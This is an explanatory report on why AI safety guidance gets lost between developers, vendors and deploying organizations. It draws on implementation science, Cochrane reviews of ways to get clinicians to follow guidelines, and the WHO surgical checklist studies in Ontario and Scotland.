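# Why safety guidance fails to reach the organizations deploying AI systems

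## How safety guidance travels, and the stages at which it is lost

Safety guidance for artificial intelligence (AI) is any instruction, warning or recommended practice meant to make the use of an AI system safer. A good deal of it comes from developers, the organizations that train AI models and release them or sell access to them. Governments, standards bodies and professional associations also write it. Much of this guidance is for deployers, the organizations that use AI systems in their own work or offer them to the public, such as hospitals, law firms, schools and shops. Guidance for deployers improves safety only if someone at a deployer acts differently.

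Safety guidance can be lost at several stages. It may go to a person with no power to act on it, or to nobody. The deployer may read it and decide not to follow it, adopt the practice in a form that no longer works, or follow it properly for a few months and then stop. Medicine has had the same problems with clinical guidelines for decades, and the research field of implementation science grew out of efforts to deal with them. The right remedy depends on which failure occurred, since sending a warning again won't help a clinic that read it the first time but had no staff to spare.

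### From developer to deployer

In an invented but ordinary case, a clinic wants a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer simple questions. It subscribes to a software vendor's product rather than training its own model. The vendor has built that product on a commercial language model, which it accesses through the model developer's programming interface and pays for by use. The vendor writes the standing instructions sent to the model with each patient's question, connects the clinic's calendar, and designs the chat window. The clinic is the deployer, the patient is the user, and the vendor is an intermediary, a firm between developer and deployer that hosts or resells someone else's model or builds a product on it.

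Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish six roles in real chains, adding suppliers of computing infrastructure and of data to the ones above. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe a network instead, because one company often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, runs a research lab, supplies models and deploys its own chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, kept more than 13,000, and found about 9,700 organizations with some part in the AI industry. That total gives a sense of scale, but it is not a count of deployers because it includes chipmakers, investors and public bodies. The search also started from 36 large model providers, so it best covers the organizations around them. A clinic whose chatbot never made the news would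 not appear. Working out what share of deployers a warning reached would first require knowing how many deployers there are.

Each party sees only its own part of the chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes application builders who send inputs to a model and receive outputs without seeing how it works, while the model's provider cannot see the components that others have put around it. In the clinic's case, the clinic sees a settings page, while the developer sees traffic from the vendor's account and may not know that it comes from a clinic.

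Organizations also differ in capacity. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, yet they fit the model to the settings where harm occurs. That paper uses "deployer" for both the clinic and firms like the vendor. Users know best what they will do with the system but may not know about faults that someone earlier in the chain has already found. A large enterprise customer can press a model provider for answers, as Hopkins and colleagues note, but a clinic with four doctors is unlikely to try.

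### The kinds of guidance and who issues them

Suppose the developer finds that its model sometimes gives wrong drug doses, and recommends that a qualified person check every answer about medication before a patient sees it. That recommendation could be passed on in several forms, and other bodies might independently issue guidance on the same risk.

| Kind of guidance | Issuer | Where it enters the clinic's chain | Force |
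|---|---|---|---|
| Model card: a document published with a model that describes its intended uses, tests, limits and risks | Developer | The vendor's engineers | Advice |
| Usage policy: rules for customers who build on the model | Developer | The vendor, which accepts it on signing up | Contract |
| Safe default: a setting that protects the user unless someone deliberately changes it | Developer or vendor | The product itself | Takes effect without a decision by the clinic |
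| Product manual and training | Vendor | Whoever runs the chatbot at the clinic | Advice or contract |
| Voluntary framework or standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); international standards bodies | Any organization that goes looking for it | Voluntary |
| Law, such as the European Union's AI Act | Legislatures and regulators | All three organizations, with different duties | Binding |
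| Professional rules | Professional bodies and courts | The clinic's doctors and nurses as individuals | Binding, with discipline for breaches |
| Direct warning about a specific flaw | Security researchers or public agencies | Whoever operates the affected system | Advice |

The developer's documents and contract terms initially reach only the vendor. For the dosing advice to reach the clinic, an engineer at the vendor has to notice it and someone has to put it in the manual. The person at the clinic who opens the manual then has to be able to assign a nurse to the work, which an office manager who bought the subscription may not be able to do.

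Legal duties cover more of the chain, but they can shift from one party to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act assigns obligations to each type of participant and treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. A firm that customizes a product heavily enough can therefore take on different duties without realizing it. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, objects that the Act's requirements for deployers are mostly procedural, such as keeping records and ensuring human oversight, and that it does not assess whether deployers have the capacity to meet them well. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, make a similar complaint about model cards, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which mostly concern the AI system or the organization that develops and manages it and leave open whether the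 receiving institution has the staff, authority and workflows to use the system responsibly.

### Implementation science

Medical researchers ran into this problem long before it had a name. Wilson and Kislov (2022), in *Implementation Science*, trace it to early studies of variation in care. In one of these, from the 1930s, Glover found that tonsillectomy rates differed widely across England and Wales, and the only plausible reason he could see was that surgeons often operated without adequate cause. In the 1950s, the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues interviewed doctors in Illinois about a new antibiotic, tetracycline, and found that uptake was strongly associated with the doctors' professional networks. Well-connected doctors seemed to learn from one another, while isolated ones learned on their own from journals and salesmen. Around 1990, after medicine had begun turning evidence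 into written guidelines, Jonathan Lomas and others in Canada recognized that guidelines alone were unlikely to change what doctors did.

The name "implementation science" came from a journal that began in 2006. In its opening editorial, *Welcome to Implementation Science*, Eccles and Mittman (2006) defined implementation research as the scientific study of ways to get research findings and other evidence-based practices taken up systematically in everyday care. Wilson and Kislov doubt that the field is a science and call the term a publishing construct, though a useful one for bringing together work from psychology, sociology and economics.

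Advocates of implementation science often say that research takes 17 years to enter practice. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) examined the usual citation for this figure, a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. They found that 17 years was an average over earlier studies that differed by specialty and in what they counted as entry into practice. Balas and Boren's own analysis of nine clinical areas gave 15.6 years from a landmark study to a 50% rate of use. The finding took 6.3 of those years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, and another 9.3 to get from there into practice. A newer estimate by Khan and colleagues, reported in *So what?*, is similar, with an average of 15 years and a range of 13 to 21 for five cancer-control practices.

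Studies that follow a recommendation step by step show where uptake stalls, which an average delay does not. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations to find what share of doctors knew of each one, agreed with it, adopted it and adhered to it. The share fell at every step, to a median of 34% for adherence. For recommendations about drugs, the largest drop came between adoption and adherence, meaning that doctors took up the advice but did not follow it consistently. For recommendations about medical management, it came earlier, between knowing of the advice and agreeing with it.

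Doctors can know about guidance without following it. *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* found that 92% of participating doctors at a teaching hospital in Khartoum knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% reported using them, but adherence was 38%. Measuring awareness alone would have made the guidelines look successful. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the whole path as a leaky pipe and extend it to seven steps. The last two depend on the patient, who must accept the treatment and then keep to it. AI guidance also depends on the end user. If a chatbot's first answer reaches a patient, the patient can still act on it after the clinic's nurse corrects the dose.

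Two frameworks supply most of the field's terms for these losses. Glasgow, Vogt and Boles (1999), in *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions*, proposed judging a health programme on five dimensions, abbreviated RE-AIM: reach, efficacy (effectiveness in later versions), adoption, implementation and maintenance. They complained that evaluations too often left most of these out. Proctor and colleagues (2011), in *Outcomes for implementation research*, separated the results of an effort to introduce a treatment from the results of the treatment itself. They called the former "implementation outcomes" and listed eight: acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity, cost, penetration (the share of eligible people who receive the practice) and sustainability.

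Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility largely describe what people think of a practice, while adoption, fidelity and penetration describe what they do. Researchers have studied opinions more often. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 400 studies that cited the 2011 paper and found that about half had examined acceptability and only 16% had examined sustainability.

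### Reach, adoption, fidelity and sustainment

Four terms, adapted slightly from those frameworks, are enough to identify where most failures of AI safety guidance occur. The dosing advice can illustrate all four terms.

The reach of a piece of guidance is the share of its intended organizations in which someone who can act on it receives it. Advice meant for a clinic has not reached the clinic if it sits in the vendor's files, or in the inbox of a receptionist who cannot assign nurses to carry it out. Reach does not require agreement, so a medical director who reads the advice and thinks it excessive still counts as reached.

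RE-AIM measures reach among individuals, the people who are supposed to benefit, and adoption among settings such as clinics or schools. Researchers often confuse the two levels, according to *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, a twenty-year review of the framework. This report counts organizations for both measures because guidance for deployers is written for organizations. The drawback is that a hospital group with a million patients counts the same as a village practice.

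Adoption is an organization's decision to take up a practice and its first attempt to carry it out. The clinic adopts the practice when the medical director agrees to have medication answers checked and a nurse checks the first batch. If the clinic only writes the rule into a policy binder, it has not adopted the practice, although it would count as a yes in a survey of whether clinics "have a policy."

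Fidelity is how closely the actual practice matches the specified one. The developer advised checking every answer about medication before the patient sees it. A nurse who reads the week's transcripts on Friday afternoon has adopted the advice, but with low fidelity, because patients have already read the answers by then. Legara and colleagues list this kind of failure, in which human review has become nominal, among the risks of public-sector AI.

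Some departures from the specification are reasonable. Organizations may deliberately adapt a practice to local conditions, and the change may keep or lose what made the practice work. A clinic probably keeps it by having a pharmacist do the checks instead of a nurse, but probably loses it by checking only one answer in ten. Since organizations will adapt practices anyway, the RE-AIM review recommends recording adaptations and studying their effects rather than trying to suppress adaptation. That is harder when AI guidance doesn't state which part is essential, because the clinic then has to guess.

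Sustainment is whether the practice continues after the first effort, through changes of staff, software and model. It differs from fidelity because a clinic can check every answer faithfully and still stop when the nurse who does the checking leaves. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* reports that many health interventions lapse some time after organizations adopt them. For AI in industry, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) concludes that good practice depends less on any single tool than on conditions that let it last, such as building the work into ordinary delivery. AI adds a difficulty that a blood-pressure guideline does not have, because the vendor may switch to another model overnight. Staff may then continue a check designed around the old model's errors while the new model makes different ones.

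None of the four terms covers effectiveness, meaning whether the practice works. If nurses reading chatbot answers miss most wrong doses, a clinic could do perfectly at every stage and still protect hardly anyone. Effectiveness is not fully separate from the stages, though, because it can depend on who carries out the practice. Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, cite a hospital programme that was highly effective at helping people stop smoking when a trained counsellor delivered it but ineffective when respiratory therapists did. Wilson and Kislov describe implementation science as concerned with practices that already have evidence behind them, but a deployer can follow AI guidance for years without anyone having tested whether it prevents harm.

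### An invented example with numbers

If each stage passes on a fixed share of the organizations that arrive at it, the number left at the end is a product:

organizations still following the practice = intended audience × reach × adoption × fidelity × sustainment

In this made-up example, guidance is meant for 1,000 deployers. It reaches 60% of them, 50% of those reached adopt the practice, 50% of the adopters carry it out as specified, and 70% of those continue. The example treats fidelity, meaning whether an adopter carries out the practice as specified, as yes or no. The table shows how many deployers remain after each stage, then repeats the calculation with reach raised to 100% and, separately, with fidelity raised to 80%.

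| Stage | Original rates | Reach raised to 100% | Fidelity raised to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Adopted | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Carried out as specified | 150 | 250 | 240 |
| Continued | 105 | 175 | 168 |

Getting the guidance to every deployer raises the total from 105 to 175. Helping existing adopters implement it better gives nearly as many, 168, and means working with 300 organizations instead of finding 400 new ones. Perfect adoption or perfect fidelity would each double the total to 210, a larger gain than perfect reach, even though more organizations are lost at reach (400) than at adoption (300) or fidelity (150). This is because the total is found by multiplying the rates at each stage, so the gain from improving a stage depends on the proportional increase in its rate.

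Glasgow and colleagues did similar arithmetic for a hypothetical health department choosing between two ways of helping smokers quit. A telephone service attracted 80% of the smokers referred to it but had a small effect on each, while an intensive group course attracted 25% and had a much larger effect. After deductions for uneven recruitment, uneven benefit and side effects, multiplying reach by effect gave 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 for the phone service and 0.13 × 0.60 = 0.078 for the course, so the course looked better. The ranking reversed when they considered how many organizations would adopt each programme and deliver it consistently, which they scored at 0.22 for the phone service and 0.04 for the course. They acknowledged that multiplying such scores has not been proven better than adding or weighting them, and that a single total can hide important differences.

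### Why the stages are not independent

The formula accounts for how much guidance is lost at each stage, but it has a serious weakness as a forecast because it assumes that a change at one stage doesn't affect the rates at the others.

Organizations that are easy to reach tend to be the ones able to comply. Terren contrasts a multinational that has in-house lawyers and audit routines with a small human-resources platform running an off-the-shelf AI tool. Both can fall into the same legal risk category, but the multinational probably has staff whose job includes reading guidance and a budget to act on it. Extending reach from 60% to 100% therefore brings in organizations more like the small platform. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 25% of those 400 newcomers adopt the practice, 30% of those adopters follow it as specified, and half of those who follow it as specified continue.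 Universal reach then adds only 15 organizations, for a total of 120 instead of the 175 given by the simple product.

Demanding more of deployers can also reduce adoption. If the developer tightened its specification and offered closer supervision, fidelity might rise to 80% while adoption fell from 50% to 30% because clinics decided it was too much work. The result would be about 101, slightly worse than at the start. Glasgow and colleagues included the same trade-off in their smoking example, where fewer organizations adopted the more intensive programme.

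Some conditions have to be in place before others can matter. Legara and colleagues describe two AI projects in a large public education system, one to estimate young pupils' body measurements from photographs and the other to detect early signs of reading difficulty in recorded speech. Both worked well enough technically but stalled for institutional reasons. In the speech project, rules on consent, ethics and data retention determined which frontline staff could lawfully see a child's risk score, and therefore who could carry out the human review that responsible use required. Training in careful review would not have helped a teacher who lacked permission to open the file. Legara and colleagues present the projects as illustrations, not as a validated theory, but a similar dependence could plausibly arise in the clinic, where patient-privacy rules would determine who may read the transcripts.

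Deployers also do not fail independently of one another. If one vendor supplies 200 of the 1,000 clinics and leaves the dosing advice out of its manual, all 200 miss it for a reason unrelated to their own effort. The same vendor could issue one software update that holds every medication answer for review by default. The 200 clinics would then not each have to decide to adopt the practice, though each would still need someone to do the reviewing.

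Nobody can yet say with confidence how strong these connections are, even in medicine. Of the 400 studies in the 2023 review by Proctor and colleagues, 21 tested whether one implementation outcome was related to another. Sustainability appeared most often in those tests. Three studies tested its relationship to fidelity, and two tested its relationship to adoption.

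## What medicine has learned about getting guidance followed

Medical researchers have run several hundred randomized trials of ways to get clinicians to follow guidance. In a typical trial, they randomly choose some doctors or clinics to receive a printed guideline, a course or a regular report on their own prescribing, while the rest receive nothing. They then compare how often each group follows the guidance. If doctors who received the guideline give a recommended drug to 54% of eligible patients, and the other doctors give it to 50%, the effect is 4 percentage points. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research, has pooled the tr
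ials for each of the main methods.

The trials measure adoption and fidelity together. They show little about reach, because the researchers usually deliver the guidance themselves and so know it arrived.

### Trials of six channels

Passive dissemination, which means publishing or sending guidance without further help, measurement or consequences, is the cheapest channel and the closest to publishing a model card. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* covers 84 studies of it, 32 of them randomized trials. In the randomized trials, clinicians who received printed material followed the recommended practice more often than those who received nothing, by a median of 4 percentage points. Their patients' health probably improved little or not at all. One trial with 139 professionals found no clear difference between electronic and paper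 versions of the same document, with the electronic version doing 2 percentage points worse. Four points is a small effect, but a mailing can reach every doctor in a country, so the common complaint that publishing guidance achieves nothing is a little too strong.

The other channels take more work, and each has its own Cochrane review. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers courses, seminars and workshops. *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers visits in which a trained person goes to clinicians' workplace to talk through a practice with them. *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* pools the trials that recruited people whom nearby clinicians find credible and who teach them informally. *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* covers prompts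 that appear while a doctor is ordering a drug or a test. *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026 and by far the largest of the reviews, covers measuring what people do and showing them the result against a standard.

| Channel | Studies in the review | Comparison behind the figure | Gain in recommended practice, in percentage points | Search ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or electronic guidance alone | 84 (32 randomized) | Guidance against nothing | Median 4 (1 to 9) | 2019 |
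| Educational meetings | 215 | Meetings, alone or as the main part of a package, against nothing | Median 4.0 (0.3 to 13.0); mean 6.8 | 2016 |
| Outreach visits | 69 | Interventions that included a visit, against nothing | Median 5.6 (3.0 to 9.0) | 2007 |
| Local opinion leaders | 24 | Any intervention with leaders against anything without them | Median 10.8 (3.5 to 14.6) | 2018 |
| Computer reminders | 28 | Care with the reminder against care without it | Median 4.2 (0.8 to 18.8) | 2008 |
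| Audit and feedback | 292 | Feedback, usually alongside other help, against no feedback | Median 2.7 (0.0 to 8.6); mean 6.2 | 2020 |

The ranges in brackets contain the middle half of the results.

### Audit and feedback

The two figures for audit and feedback come from the same 177 trials, which reported 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received the right drug. The median is the middle result. The mean is a weighted average, in which Cochrane's reviewers gave larger trials more weight and adjusted for trials that reported several outcomes. A few big successes also raise a mean without moving a median. If five invented trials had gains of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 19 points, the median would be 3 and the unweighted mean 6.2. The real results are skewed the same way, and in about a quarter of them feedback changed nothing or made practice worse. A single clinic should probably expect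 a result nearer the median, but the mean matters more to a health ministry paying for feedback in a thousand clinics.

Some of the successes are very large. Ivers and Foy's *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (2025) describes a trial, in 25 rural Chinese hospitals, of ways to cut antibiotic prescriptions for children with colds and similar infections. Doctors reviewed one another's prescribing rates at monthly meetings, and the top tenth of prescribers had to explain why they had departed from the guidelines. The hospitals also trained doctors and spoke to parents. Within six months the prescribing rate fell from 82% to 40%, while in the comparison hospitals it fell from 75% to 70%. After adjustment, the researchers estimated the effect at 29 percentage points.

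In a trial across 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, practices received quarterly reports comparing them with the top 25% of their peers, along with visits and software for finding the relevant patients. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but the package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which depend on what the patient does. Ivers and Foy take this as support for aiming feedback at things the recipient controls.

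To find out which kinds of feedback work better, Cochrane's reviewers compared trials with and without a given feature, allowing for how well clinicians performed at the start and how much other help they received. Gains were larger when the report gave a clinician's own figures instead of the team's and compared them with top performers or a benchmark. They were also larger when a respected local colleague took part, when clinicians could discuss the results, when someone helped them engage with the feedback, and when it came with a plan of action. Neither comparison with the average of all peers nor the number of measures in the report made a significant difference.

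These associations come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, and at least one has reversed between reviews. In the 2026 review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. An earlier version covering 140 trials, which *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarizes, had found larger gains when clinicians received feedback more than once. Trials that directly compare two kinds of feedback would be better evidence, but for a long time there were few of them. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* reports that a still earlier review, of 85 trials, contained only five such comparisons. The head-to-head trials now available favor feedback that compares clinicians with their peers over feedback with no comparison. They also support designs that help clinicians identify the most urgent cases.

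According to control theory, the psychological theory that Ivers and Foy use to explain feedback, a clinician compares the reported figure with the desired one, is dissatisfied with the gap, and works to close it. This process can fail if the clinician decides that "my patients are different" or that the data are wrong, and sometimes the clinician is right. It can also fail if the clinician accepts the figure but doesn't know how to improve it. Endoscopists in one study responded to feedback by gaming the measure to appear to meet their targets. Many trials also used a minimal version of the method. Of the 62 older studies that *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* analyses, 47% gave feedback only once and 61% neither set a goal nor offered a plan.

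### Why the table is not a ranking

Opinion leaders have the highest figure in the table, but it is not directly comparable with the others. It combines trials of leaders alone with trials of leaders plus courses or other help, and the comparison groups sometimes received help too. For trials in which both groups received the same other help and only the leaders differed, Cochrane reports a median gain of 7.1 points, with a middle range from −1.4 to 19. Most of the opinion-leader trials also described poorly what the leaders did, so a hospital trying to copy the result would not know what to ask its leaders to do.

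Most of the feedback trials combined feedback with other help. Of the groups that Cochrane examined, 56% also received education and 15% received reminders. Gains were larger where clinicians received more additional help, so part of the effect in the feedback row is probably due to meetings and reminders, which have their own rows.

Results also depend on how often clinicians already followed the recommendation. Those who follow it for 95% of patients cannot improve by more than 5 percentage points. Both the feedback review and the review of meetings found larger gains where practice was poor at the start. The type of practice matters too. Cochrane found that outreach visits improved prescribing consistently, by a median of 4.8 points, with the middle half of results between 3.0 and 6.5. For other practices, the middle half ran from 3.6 to 16.0, and the reviewers could not explain the variation.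 Only a few trials have compared channels directly. In eight of them, outreach visits did slightly better than the alternative, usually audit and feedback.

The safer reading of the table is that all six channels usually help, but only modestly. Reminders are a good example because a newer and much larger analysis also reports how many patients received the recommended care without them. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 108 studies of on-screen prompts and found that the share of patients receiving recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The median share in the control groups was 39.4%, so a typical prompt would raise it to about 45% and leave more than half of patients without the recommended care. The share of patients who reached health targets, such as a blood-pressure goal,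 rose by a median of only 0.3 points.

Clinicians often ignore the prompts. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues found that they used such systems 34.2% of the time, according to Healthcare Economist's *How often do clinicians use computerized clinical decision support systems?* Only 12.4% of otherwise suitable studies had reported usage rates at all. A trial that finds no effect may therefore have tested a prompt that hardly anyone followed or even looked at. Kwan and colleagues found gains 4.8 points larger where doctors had to record a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points larger where they could carry it out from within the prompt, but neither feature explained much of the variation between trials.

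### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a checklist for surgical teams in 2008, and researchers have since studied it in a small group of committed hospitals and across whole health systems. The checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical checks, such as counting sponges and needles. Others require people to talk to each other. For example, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong.

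In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals were in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme within weeks.

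Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with about 106,000 after it. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths.

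The two results conflict, though less than the headlines suggest. Many of the Ontario operations were minor, and about a fifth were on the eye, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the 2009 study's four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be due to chance. The Ontario data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but are hard to reconcile with a fall of a third, let alone a half.

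### Poor fidelity or a weaker checklist

Many critics of the Ontario study blamed the hospitals for using the checklist badly. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, but these were their own counts, usually made by a nurse in the operating room. Lucian Leape of Harvard was among those who doubted the figures. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes his editorial, which appeared in the same journal as the study. In the 2009 study, where trained staff collected data on six of the safety steps, the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to only 56.7%. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in 39% of operations. It would be surprising if Ontario's teams had done so much better than either.

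The Dutch data link full completion of the checklist to fewer deaths, but they cannot show how many deaths better completion would have prevented. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it, 16% higher where teams completed part of it (a difference that could be chance), and 57% higher where they skipped it. But a team that skips the checklist works much as it did before the checklist existed, so its patients' odds of death should be about the same as before. They were probably higher because teams tend to skip the checklist for the sickest patients. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, make this point about emergencies, in which teams have less time and patients are more likely to die. This would make full completion partly a sign of a healthier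 patient.

Urbach and colleagues also questioned the 2009 result. A before-and-after study has no comparison group, so the effect of anything else that changed can be mistaken for an effect of the checklist. The apparent benefit was larger than one would expect from all the checklist's items combined, and several of them, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had been standard in North America for decades. Earlier research had also suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of operative deaths. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them, although Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

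The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, which critics could fairly point out. But it was large and included nearly every hospital, which leaves less room for publishing only the successes. When it appeared, no randomized trial had shown that a surgical checklist worked. The study recommended designs such as the stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals or departments start using a practice at different times in a random order. Haugen and colleagues have since run a stepped-wedge trial of the WHO checklist, and that trial is listed in the references of Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

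Results from Scotland are more favourable and cover a longer period. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, examined 6.8 million hospital admissions for surgery. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. The rate was almost flat before the checklist, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and fell by about 0.02 a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. This comparison is a better control than Ontario or the eight hospitals had. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the study cannot isolate the checklist's effect. Atul Gawande, who led the checklist's introduction and co-wrote the Scottish study, credited a "multi-year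 effort" in the Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths*.

It is plausible that the 2009 study overstated a real benefit and that many Ontario hospitals then lost much of that benefit through the way they used the checklist. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because nobody independently watched Ontario's teams at work. A hospital could report 99% compliance whether its teams stopped and talked or a nurse ticked the boxes alone.

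### Strict copying or local adaptation

The eight hospitals in the 2009 study translated the checklist where necessary and adjusted it to their own way of working. People who favour adaptation can cite this, because staff are more likely to skip a checklist that interrupts their work at the wrong moment. Those who favour fidelity can reply that the hospitals kept the three pauses and the spoken confirmations, and that a practice will fail without the parts that make it work, however well it suits the staff.

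In Ontario, 92 hospitals sent Urbach and colleagues a copy of their checklist. Of these, 79 used a version from a national patient-safety body, 9 had written their own, and 4 used WHO's. The researchers found no substantial difference in results between the versions. This is weak evidence about wording, because no version had a clear effect and some groups were tiny, but it does not support the idea that the checklist failed in Ontario because hospitals rewrote it.

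Much of the disagreement is about which part of the checklist produces the benefit. It may be the items themselves, in which case a hospital can change the discussion around them as long as someone gives the antibiotic on time and counts the sponges. Or the benefit may come from getting a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse to speak to one another before the incision. A hospital could then rewrite the items fairly freely but could not let one person fill in the form. Urbach and colleagues noted that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies with large effects had added extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists. That fits the second explanation, though it could equally mean that the training produced the effects. Rewording items is unlikely to overcome resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors, which was the most common obstacle in earlier studies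 described in *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*.

A hospital can also copy the practice while leaving out the help that came with it. Each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local project leader, management support, data on its own shortcomings, training materials and a visit from the main researchers. Staff therefore received something close to feedback, an opinion leader, a course and an outreach visit all at once. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals reported some special effort or education when they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues said that Ontario's approach followed WHO's recommendations and resembled those of many other places, including South Carolina and Oregon. If so, Ontario's results may be closer than the 2009 study's to what usually happens when a checklist is introduced.

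Audit and feedback has the same difficulty. Organizations outside trials often lack the time or money to do everything the research recommends, and Ivers and Foy say it is hard to know how much they can leave out before the small benefit disappears. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign organizations to a full or a reduced version.

### How long the effects last

Most of this evidence covers only months. Half of the opinion-leader trials followed clinicians for 12 months or less, and the longest followed them for 30. For educational meetings, Cochrane's reviewers found larger effects in studies with shorter follow-up. People may gradually return to old habits, but the pattern could also reflect other differences between the studies. The eight-hospital checklist study began collecting its second set of data in the first week of use, when enthusiasm was presumably highest.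 The main Ontario comparison ended six months after each hospital adopted the checklist.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Scotland, where surgical deaths kept falling slowly after the checklist's introduction period and showed no sign of returning to the old rate by 2014. But a death rate cannot show whether teams were still using the checklist properly or whether other parts of the safety programme were keeping deaths down. In Ontario, reported compliance was 98% or more from mid-2010 into 2013, but nobody independently checked what the teams were doing. To find out whether a safety practice has lasted, researchers would need to watch teams carry it out several years later, and few have funding for that.

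### From hospitals to companies that deploy AI

One argument for applying these findings to AI is that the problem is similar. In both fields, busy people receive sound advice from a distant body, the advice competes with the day's work, and nobody notices if they don't follow it. Some deployers of AI are hospitals, where the clinicians who must check the output of an AI transcription tool are the same sort of people, working in the same setting, as the subjects of these trials. The trials also covered a wide range of practices, from vaccination to ordering tests, and found small gains in most of them.

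AI products might make some of these channels less work to run. The vendor in the earlier clinic example could automatically log each time the nurse checks a medication answer and send the clinic a monthly figure alongside that of the best-performing clinics, so no one would have to read through paper records. The vendor could also add a prompt that lets the nurse approve or correct an answer on the spot and asks for a reason if she skips the check. Both features were associated with larger gains in the studies of on-screen prompts.

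The first reason to doubt that these findings apply to organizations deploying AI is that the recipients were doctors in 81% of the feedback trials. Doctors share a long training and a professional standard, and many of them care what respected colleagues think of their work. Feedback relies on that, because it assumes people who learn of a shortfall will want to fix it. A shop manager who learns that staff check only 30% of a chatbot's answers may reasonably ask what checking the rest would cost, particularly if mistakes fall on customers who never complain. It's also unclear who the local opinion leader would be for a shop, a school and a letting agency that use the same chatbot.

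The trials mostly tried to change what clinicians did in organizations that already had the staff and authority to act, which many deployers lack. A company also can't act on feedback if its vendor controls the setting that needs changing. Even in medicine, where evidence usually supported the guidance, health improved much less than practice did, so a deployer that raises its compliance with untested advice by 5 points may have made nobody safer.

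The most awkward precedent is Ontario, where a practice that had apparently halved deaths in eight hospitals had no detectable effect on deaths in 101 others, within the same profession and using much the same form. If a result can shrink that much between groups of hospitals, there is little reason to expect the figures in the table to hold for a retailer, and it would be rash to plan around the 6.2 points. The direction of the findings is a better guide than their size. It is reasonable to expect that publishing advice will change a little, that help and measurement will usually add something, and that self-reported compliance will overstate what people do.

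Researchers can run trials outside medicine instead of relying on analogy, as security researchers have done with warnings to website operators. AI vendors are unusually well placed to run such trials. A vendor that plans to make review of medication answers the default for 200 clinics could switch it on for 20 clinics a month, in random order, and compare wrong doses reaching patients in clinics that have it and clinics still waiting for it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, would add little to the cost of a rollout the vendor had already planned.

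## Risk information in Hugging Face model cards

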